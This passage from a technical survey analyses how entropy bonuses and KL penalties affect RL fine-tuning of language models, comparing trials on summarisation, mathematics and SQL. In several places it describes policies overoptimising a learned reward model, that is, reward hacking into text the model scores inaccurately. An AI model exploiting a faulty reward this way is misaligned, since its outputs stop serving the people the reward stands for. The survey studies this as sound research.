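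The larger model did worse. At learning rates of 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, none of its runs with an entropy bonus and no reference beat the starting model. KL-penalised training gave strong results with the same number of updates at 10⁻⁶, which is 10 to 20 times higher, so an overly high learning rate is unlikely to explain the failures.

Çağatan and Akgün also tracked each policy's KL from the reference. It rose at first and then grew very slowly in good KL-penalised runs, but grew almost linearly in the entropy runs. The two model sizes ended at nearly the same KL, yet only the smaller one still wrote good summaries, so a KL that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

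The KL between successive policies also kept increasing in the entropy runs, including the successful ones, while it stayed stable under the KL penalty. PPO-style clipping did not prevent the failures. With the larger model, the policy still overoptimised when Çağatan and Akgün reduced the clipping limit from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001.

A KL penalty does not always prevent overoptimisation either. They compared two penalised runs that differed only in β, and one of them overoptimised. In their account, the penalty helps by lowering the effective reward of samples far from the reference. The cross-entropy term does this, because it grows as a sample becomes less likely under the reference.

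Their claim that entropy makes reward hacking worse has weaker support. Entropy rose in the overoptimised runs and fell or stayed stable in the good ones, but the policy moving into text that the reward model scores inaccurately could cause both the higher entropy and the overoptimisation. At the low learning rate, the small model also did about equally well with and without an entropy bonus.

They then reversed the sign and penalised entropy. This prevented overoptimisation in the smaller model, even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In the larger model it either stalled learning or failed to prevent overoptimisation. The identity may explain the partial success. Penalising entropy adds a multiple of log π to the reward, and log π equals log π_ref at the start of training, so the penalty initially matches the cross-entropy term. As the policy changes, log π diverges from log π_ref, and nothing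 keeps the policy near its starting point.

### Why stored pairs are safer

Çağatan and Akgün consider several reasons why SimPO avoids these failures. A low learning rate helps, but it can't be the only reason, because one published SimPO configuration for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than DPO.

Another possible reason is the margin. In DPO, the difference between the reference's log-probabilities for the two responses acts like a margin that varies from pair to pair. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the smaller Pythia model with DPO, the batch average of this difference stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a fixed margin might have a similar effect. However, batch averages can hide large differences between pairs. They also note that SimPO performs about as well as DPO in some settings with a margin of zero, so the margin cannot be essential.

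SimPO's use of stored data is a more convincing explanation. An online entropy bonus gives extra reward to any improbable string the policy samples, and the next update makes that string more likely. SimPO only changes the relative probabilities of responses that people or other models have already written, and never samples from the policy. The policy also starts from a model that writes sensible text, and small updates keep it near that starting point even though the loss has no term that does so.

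This protection depends on the learning rate. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the smaller model on the Reddit summaries using SimPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, it overoptimised at every margin they tried, and larger margins made the problem worse. SimPO did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Offline training without a reference therefore also needed smaller steps on this task, so the contrast with online training is less sharp than their abstract suggests.

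### Entropy bonuses with verifiers

A verifier is harder to exploit than a sentiment classifier because gibberish rarely ends in the right answer. The trials that used verifiers mostly had trouble with the coefficient on the entropy bonus.

*Magistral* tested an entropy bonus with the same coefficient in two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy still fell when the model trained on mathematics alone, but it rose far too high when the model trained on mathematics and code together. The main recipe used GRPO without a reference penalty, and most of the reward depended on checking answers or running tests.

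The token example suggests that this could happen because the coefficient at which wrong tokens take over depends on how much the right token raises the expected reward, which differs between datasets. The same coefficient can be too weak where a few tokens earn much more reward than the rest and too strong where the choice of token hardly affects the reward. *Magistral* does not test this explanation, but its curves show that a coefficient tuned on one dataset can fail on another.

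The developers instead raised the upper clipping limit, which determines how far a token's probability can grow in an update. Entropy then stayed up on mathematics but fell on the mixed data. Unlike an entropy bonus, a higher limit helps an unlikely token gain probability only if the token appears in a response that scored above average, so the reward still determines which tokens become more likely.

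They also considered using a KL term to control entropy. They found that it "primarily hinders training", and their reason was that they expected the model to end up writing very differently from its starting point. This is an objection to the cross-entropy term, which penalizes the policy for text to which the starting model assigns a low probability, even if the text contains better reasoning. They tried a reference that followed a moving average of the policy's weights, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping limit by hand.

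Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, measured how adding an entropy bonus to a GRPO objective with no reference term affects accuracy. One experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 7,500 problems, and the other trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 40,000 problems. The table gives the average percentage score on six mathematics benchmarks.

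| Training | Qwen mathematics model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 50.3 |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 61.6 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 45.2 | 62.5 |
| GRPO with Shen's modified bonus | 46.8 | 64.4 |

The ordinary entropy bonus didn't help the models much, though it didn't ruin them. In the first experiment, entropy started to fluctuate sharply after about 175 steps, and accuracy stopped improving around the same time.

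Shen blames the huge number of possible responses and the small number of good ones. In a simulated problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal but not when there were 5 or fewer. Shen also proves an upper bound on how far a policy trained with the bonus can fall short of the best reward. Part of this bound is

α · T · log( V / N^(1/T) )

where T is the maximum length of a response, V the size of the vocabulary and N the number of optimal responses. This part grows with length and vocabulary, as the counting argument would suggest, but the bound is too loose to predict the size of the loss. With α = 0.002, 3,072 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 and one optimal response, it comes to about 73, while a correct answer typically earns a reward of 1.

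The modified bonus computes entropy after excluding the least likely tokens, which made up a third of the vocabulary in the first experiment. Its coefficient also rises or falls when entropy leaves a chosen range. Excluding unlikely tokens restores a little of what the reference supplied, but the tokens are chosen by the policy's own ranking. Removing a third of the vocabulary reduces log V by only 0.4 out of about 12, so the bound does not explain the gain in accuracy. In a separate comparison, fixed and adaptive coefficients gave similar scores, but with the fixed one entropy grew out of control and responses became longer and more repetitive.

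*What Broke & Why* describes the same difficulty in a 4-billion-parameter search agent. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was small, and the output turned into noise when it was large. The book concludes that no constant bonus is stable, because the reward's pressure on entropy changes during training.

That is too strong as a claim about the objective, which has exactly one optimum for any fixed reward and positive α. It is more plausible as a description of training runs that never settle at that optimum. The version of the agent that kept its entropy in a moderate range used no entropy bonus. It used Clip-Cov, which blocks updates on a small number of high-covariance tokens, while the related KL-Cov method penalises them.

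### What separates these trials from a clean test

An ideal test of the cross-entropy term would compare an entropy bonus with a full KL penalty at the same coefficient and change nothing else. Çağatan and Akgün came closest, using the same task and algorithm for both, but they divided the entropy term by the length of the response and did not divide the KL penalty. For a 40-token summary, this makes the entropy term 40 times weaker at the same nominal coefficient. They tried a range of coefficients, which makes it less likely that this difference alone caused the failures.

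The coefficients in the other trials are just as hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the entropy of each response, while Shen fixed a coefficient. Summing entropy over a 1,000-token response instead of averaging it also makes a coefficient of 0.002 a thousand times stronger.

The type of reward probably matters more. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a hedge that limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting it. This fits the trials, where the worst failures came with a classifier or a learned reward model. However, the trials with verifiers also used newer models and different tasks, so the comparison is indirect. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds strong results both with and without an entropy bonus and concludes that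 the value of the bonus depends heavily on context.

The way researchers generate text for evaluation can also hide the damage. Çağatan and Akgün generally took the most likely token at each step, and Shen sampled at a temperature of 0.6 from at most 20 candidate tokens at each step. Both methods discard the unlikely tokens, where an entropy bonus without a reference does much of its harm. A policy could score well on these tests and still produce nonsense when sampled at a temperature of 1, as it is during training.

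## Trials that vary or remove the whole penalty

Most trainers use a single β to scale the entropy bonus and the cross-entropy term together, or set it to zero. Comparing runs at different values of β therefore measures the net effect of both terms. By the sign rule for a single step, the penalty should generally push entropy up once training has made the policy sharper than its reference, and push it down if the policy is flatter.

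### A sweep on summaries of Reddit posts

An early test gave evidence against the entropy-bonus reading. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO with a learned reward model and a KL penalty in the reward. The reference model was LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning on example summaries. They usually set β to 0.05, and also tried 0.01, 0.5 and 1.

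To measure diversity, they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. They counted distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length, and measured how far apart the summaries' embeddings were. They also counted contradictions between sentences from different summaries. At β = 0.05, the trained policy scored much lower than the reference on the first two measures and about the same on contradictions.

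Kirk and colleagues found that a larger β gave less varied summaries of the same post, and that GPT-4 generally chose those summaries over the reference summaries less often. If the penalty worked mainly as an entropy bonus, a larger β should have preserved more variety.

This also conflicts with the formula for the optimum. As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference model, which was the more varied one. Unless the trainers rescale the reward model's scores, a 4-to-1 preference among raters multiplies the odds of the preferred summary over the other by 4 at β = 1 but by 4¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.01. The policy trained with β = 0.01 should therefore have been nearly deterministic, and the one trained with β = 1 fairly varied.

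The runs therefore probably ended far from their optima. One possible reason is that Kirk and colleagues normalised the advantages, which rescales them to a standard size in every batch. When a strong penalty holds the policy near the reference, the true differences between responses become small, so the rescaling amplifies noise.

Noise in the updates can lower entropy by itself. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, gave every sampled response the same reward, so that the expected update was zero. The entropy of their model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, still drifted down during training. It also fell when every reward was −1, even though most individual updates then raised entropy. They prove that such noise lowers expected entropy wherever entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the updates, a condition that need not hold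 throughout a network.

Nobody has tested whether noise explains the summarisation results. The sweep is good evidence that raising β does not reliably recover diversity. It is weaker evidence about whether the penalty itself raises or lowers diversity, because the published comparison includes win rates and diversity but not the KL each run reached.

### Entropy at equal accuracy

A strong penalty also slows learning, and a policy that has learned less usually has more entropy. Huang and colleagues give a formula that helps to separate this from a real effect on diversity. For a prompt with right and wrong responses, let ρ be the probability that the policy answers correctly, π⁺ its distribution over correct responses, and π⁻ its distribution over wrong ones. Then

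H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ H(π⁺) + (1 − ρ) H(π⁻)

where h(ρ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ, which is at most 0.693 nats. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones.

Suppose correct responses have an entropy of 50 nats and wrong ones 200. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, total entropy falls from 170.5 to 110.7 nats. The policy loses more than a third of its entropy, but its correct responses remain as varied as before. A penalised run that stayed at 20% would look much more diverse in a training log, but only because it produced more wrong responses.

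A run's entropy can stay high because the model has learned slowly, so entropy is comparable between runs only at similar accuracy, or when measured on correct responses alone. Many reports give neither comparison, but slow learning doesn't easily explain higher entropy in a run that also has higher accuracy.

### A small penalty on database queries

*ReToolSQL* compares two GRPO runs that trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small instruction-tuned model, to turn questions into database queries. The model could execute drafts and inspect the data before giving its final query. One run had no penalty, while the other used a β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that.

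Entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 without the penalty, and to about 0.20 with the schedule. The scheduled run was 2.09 points more accurate with greedy decoding, or about 32 of the 1,534 test questions, and 1.96 points more accurate with voting over 16 samples. Reinforcement learning improved greedy accuracy by 3.33 points with the schedule and by about a third as much without the penalty.

If wrong queries are more varied than correct ones here too, slower learning would not produce this combination. The result also fits the sign rule, because the reference was the initial policy and training made the policy sharper. Clipping is unlikely to explain the result. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) shows that clipping updates with negative advantages raises entropy, while clipping those with positive advantages lowers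 it. Both effects require the policy to have moved since sampling, and the database runs used each batch for only one pass.

The small coefficient is a reason for caution. With β = 0.005, a token whose log-ratio is 2 nats receives a reverse-KL penalty of only 0.01, compared with normalised advantages that are typically around 1 in GRPO. The penalty could still add up, because it always opposes the policy's drift, while advantages change sign from one response to the next. But with one run per setting, some of the difference could be chance.

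*ReToolSQL* does not name its KL estimator either. If the code used GRPO's usual k3 loss, the update followed the gradient of the forward KL, which has no entropy bonus, so the higher entropy came from the pull toward the reference model.

The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 started with less entropy, at 0.17. This fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 during training, but the decaying penalty again gave the best results. A penalty toward a low-entropy reference model can restore only as much variety as that model has.

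### Prolonged training with a tiny coefficient

Researchers at NVIDIA used an even smaller coefficient, β = 0.0001, and trained for much longer. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

Liu, Diao and colleagues compared plain GRPO without a KL penalty against three remedies for entropy collapse: the KL penalty, a higher upper clipping limit, and an entropy bonus that switches on and off to keep entropy near a target. Entropy dropped sharply in the plain run, and each remedy reduced the drop to some degree. The adaptive bonus was the most flexible, but its target needed careful tuning. They considered the KL penalty and the higher clipping limit more robust and used both in the final recipe. They also tried sampling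 at a higher temperature, which only delayed the collapse.

They print k3 as the formula for the KL and subtract it from the objective. If the software differentiates it directly, this penalty contains no entropy bonus, so its success is not evidence for one. When the policy gives a token more probability than the reference does, the update pushes it down with strength β(1 − π_ref/π), which cannot exceed 0.0001. When the policy gives a token less, the update pushes it up with strength β(π_ref/π − 1), which reaches 1 when the token has about a ten-thousandth of its reference probability.

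Any large individual push at this β must therefore come from sampled tokens whose probability the policy has reduced to almost zero. Raising the probability of these tokens increases entropy. Each one also adds about 10,000 to the sum that estimates the KL, which might explain some of the sudden KL spikes in these runs.

*Scaling Up RL* found that reducing the lower clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy but worsened validation scores. Park and colleagues would predict the higher entropy, since the tighter limit clips more updates with negative advantages. The lower scores show that a method can raise entropy just by slowing the rate at which the policy reduces the probability of bad responses.

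### Resetting the reference

As training went on, the KL term sometimes began to dominate the loss and updates became smaller. To counter this, the NVIDIA team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's stored averages when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

The second of their eight successive runs shows the effect of a reset most clearly because it kept the settings of the first. Validation scores continued to improve after the reset. When the team instead extended the first run without a reset, the score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. Later resets often came with other changes, such as new data, a penalty for responses that fail to end, or twice as many samples per prompt. Even in the second run, the reset replaced the reference model and cleared the optimiser at the same time, so either change could have helped.

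Resetting the reference to the current policy should temporarily remove the penalty's support for entropy. The two models are identical again, so the penalty has no first-order effect on entropy at the next step. Once the policy moves away, the penalty pulls it toward a model that has already been through reinforcement learning and is probably sharper than the original reference. *Scaling Up RL* compares the extended and reset runs on validation scores, which does not test this prediction about entropy.

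By the earlier argument about moving references, repeated rounds act like one round with a smaller β. But when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum keeps the correct responses in the same proportions as the original reference, however small β becomes. Repeated resets therefore would not sharpen those proportions if each round reached its optimum.

In real rounds, the policy can stop using a correct method before the reset. The new reference then rarely uses it either, so the penalty no longer helps bring it back. Resetting after a collapse risks losing such methods permanently. The team also kept the higher clipping limit throughout, so entropy did not depend on the penalty alone.

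### The argument for removing the penalty

Cui and colleagues added a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model to the GRPO loss when training on problems with checkable answers. The penalty kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy, compared with the same training without it.

The stable entropy is consistent with the sign rule, since the unpenalised policies became very sharp, but it is also consistent with slower learning. Cui and colleagues' curve relating accuracy to entropy could help distinguish these explanations. If the penalty only slows learning, penalised runs should lie on the curve for unpenalised runs, at higher entropy and lower accuracy. A useful entropy effect would put them above the curve. Cui and colleagues did not make this comparison.

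They also tried an ordinary entropy bonus. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not improve on other baselines. The bonus could stabilise entropy with no reported loss of accuracy, while the full penalty stabilised entropy but also lowered accuracy. The pull toward the reference model may have caused that loss, although nobody matched the strengths of the bonus and the penalty.

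KL-Cov, a penalty on a few high-covariance tokens, raised both entropy and accuracy. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Entropy stayed at more than ten times the level where it flattened out under plain GRPO. KL-Cov has no fixed reference, so training could move the model as far from its starting point as needed to increase the reward.

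Advocates of removing the penalty argue that a model learning to reason at length has to write very differently from its starting point, so penalizing that difference is too conservative. *Magistral* gives much the same reason. When a verifier supplies the reward, there is also less need for a reference model to guard against reward-model errors, and dropping the reference saves memory and computation.

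*Scaling Up RL* replies that this argument often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. A model that already writes coherent chains of reasoning does not need to change as much, so a small penalty can stabilise training without stopping it from learning what it has to.

The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose a base model has to change its style enough that the average log-ratio is 0.5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats over 2,000 tokens. If the code sums the penalty over tokens, β = 0.001 makes the penalty 1, as much as the reward for a correct answer. For a fine-tuned model that needs an average log-ratio of only 0.02 nats, the penalty is 0.04 at the same β and length. With β = 0.0001, however, even the base model's penalty is 0.1, so the coefficient matters as much as the starting point.

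The experiments vary the starting model and the penalty coefficient together. Cui and colleagues started from base models, as did Huang and colleagues, who found that a strong penalty severely limited the reward. In the two studies that favour a penalty, training started from an instruction-tuned or distilled model and used coefficients of 0.005 or less. Separating the two explanations would require training a base model and a fine-tuned version of it with the same range of β, which nobody in this group did.

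Stability is another reason to keep some penalty. In Shah and colleagues' runs with stale samples, training became unstable without a penalty and stayed stable with β at 0.005. This could make a penalty worth having even if it had no useful effect on entropy.

### Why a weak penalty may not prevent collapse

A very small β looks like a good compromise in theory. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that with a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good. With any positive β, there is a single best policy, which approaches the reference model restricted to its correct responses as β approaches zero.

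At that optimum, the penalty need not reduce accuracy much. The odds of a correct answer are e^(1/β) times the reference model's odds, so a β of about 0.147 is small enough to raise a 10% success rate to 99%.

A network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Training can then only produce an imperfect policy, and Dymetman argues that a small β favors a slightly more accurate policy even if that policy has lost most of its variety. In his example with five possible responses, the reference gives the three correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the two wrong ones 0.25 each. The table adds the entropy, cross-entropy and KL, in nats, for two of the policies he compares.

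| Policy | Correct | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the correct responses | 93% | 1.278 | 1.719 | 0.441 |
| Mostly one correct response | 98% | 0.504 | 1.728 | 1.223 |

The two policies have almost equal cross-entropies, so the more varied one has a smaller penalty almost entirely because of its higher entropy. At β = 0.1, this difference is large enough to give it the higher overall score. Below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher because its extra five points of accuracy outweigh its larger penalty. The database and NVIDIA runs use coefficients far below this threshold, although the threshold depends on the example.

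Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the reward term itself. Under plain gradient ascent, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

π(i)A(i) − π(j)A(j)

If two correct answers have the same advantage of 0.6 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the rate is 0.12 in favour of the more common one. As its lead widens, it grows faster. In this account, the KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse, and it needs careful tuning to do so.

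The effect is real, but Sinha and colleagues overstate it when they say the collapse does not depend on regularisation or the optimisation algorithm. A natural-gradient step changes both answers' logits by the same amount, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. A KL penalty adds its own term to the rate of change, and at the penalised optimum two equally rewarded answers have the same ratio as in the reference model. This does not establish whether a small β can achieve that ratio in a finite training run.

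To remedy this, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its frequency among the samples. With 16 samples, a correct answer that appears eight times has its reward doubled, while one that appears once has its reward multiplied by 16. On a small grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO with an entropy bonus mostly settled on one region, while the modified version found all four. Its distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method requires a way to recognise when two responses amount to the same outcome, which is easy for grid positions but much harder for long reasoning. With this change, the KL penalty no longer has to prevent collapse and only determines how close the policy stays to the reference.

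### A penalty on correct responses only

Huang and colleagues keep the penalty but restrict it. The full KL for a prompt divides by correctness, much as the entropy does:

KL(π‖π_ref) = k(ρ, ρ_ref) + ρ KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) + (1 − ρ) KL(π⁻‖π_ref⁻)

Here k(ρ, ρ_ref) is the KL between two Bernoulli distributions whose success probabilities are the policy's and the reference's accuracy. An ordinary penalty therefore discourages the policy from becoming more accurate and from changing its distribution over incorrect responses. The paper's conditional KL uses only KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺). Penalizing it amounts to adding an entropy bonus and a cross-entropy term toward the reference, both restricted to correct responses.

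A small change to the code subtracts the average log-ratio of all the correct responses in the group from each correct response's log-ratio. If three correct responses have log-ratios of 5, 8 and 11 nats, their penalties before multiplication by β become −3, 0 and 3. The policy can still make all three more likely, but the penalty discourages it from favouring the third over the others. Wrong responses receive no penalty, and neither does a lone correct response.

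Huang and colleagues compared the conditional and ordinary penalties with GRPO on MATH, using the k1 estimator. A conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved about as much entropy among correct responses as an ordinary one with β = 0.3, and it had higher accuracy throughout 20 passes over the data. Its total entropy was slightly lower, as the formula predicts for a more accurate policy. The ordinary penalty would therefore have looked better at preserving diversity if total entropy were the only measure.

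Without any penalty, the model did best on test problems similar to its training data. On Apex2025, a much harder set of competition problems, its results collapsed even with many attempts per problem. The conditional penalty gave better results there than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. These are single runs of one small base model. However, they measure the variety of correct answers directly, so slower learning cannot explain the entropy that the penalties preserved.
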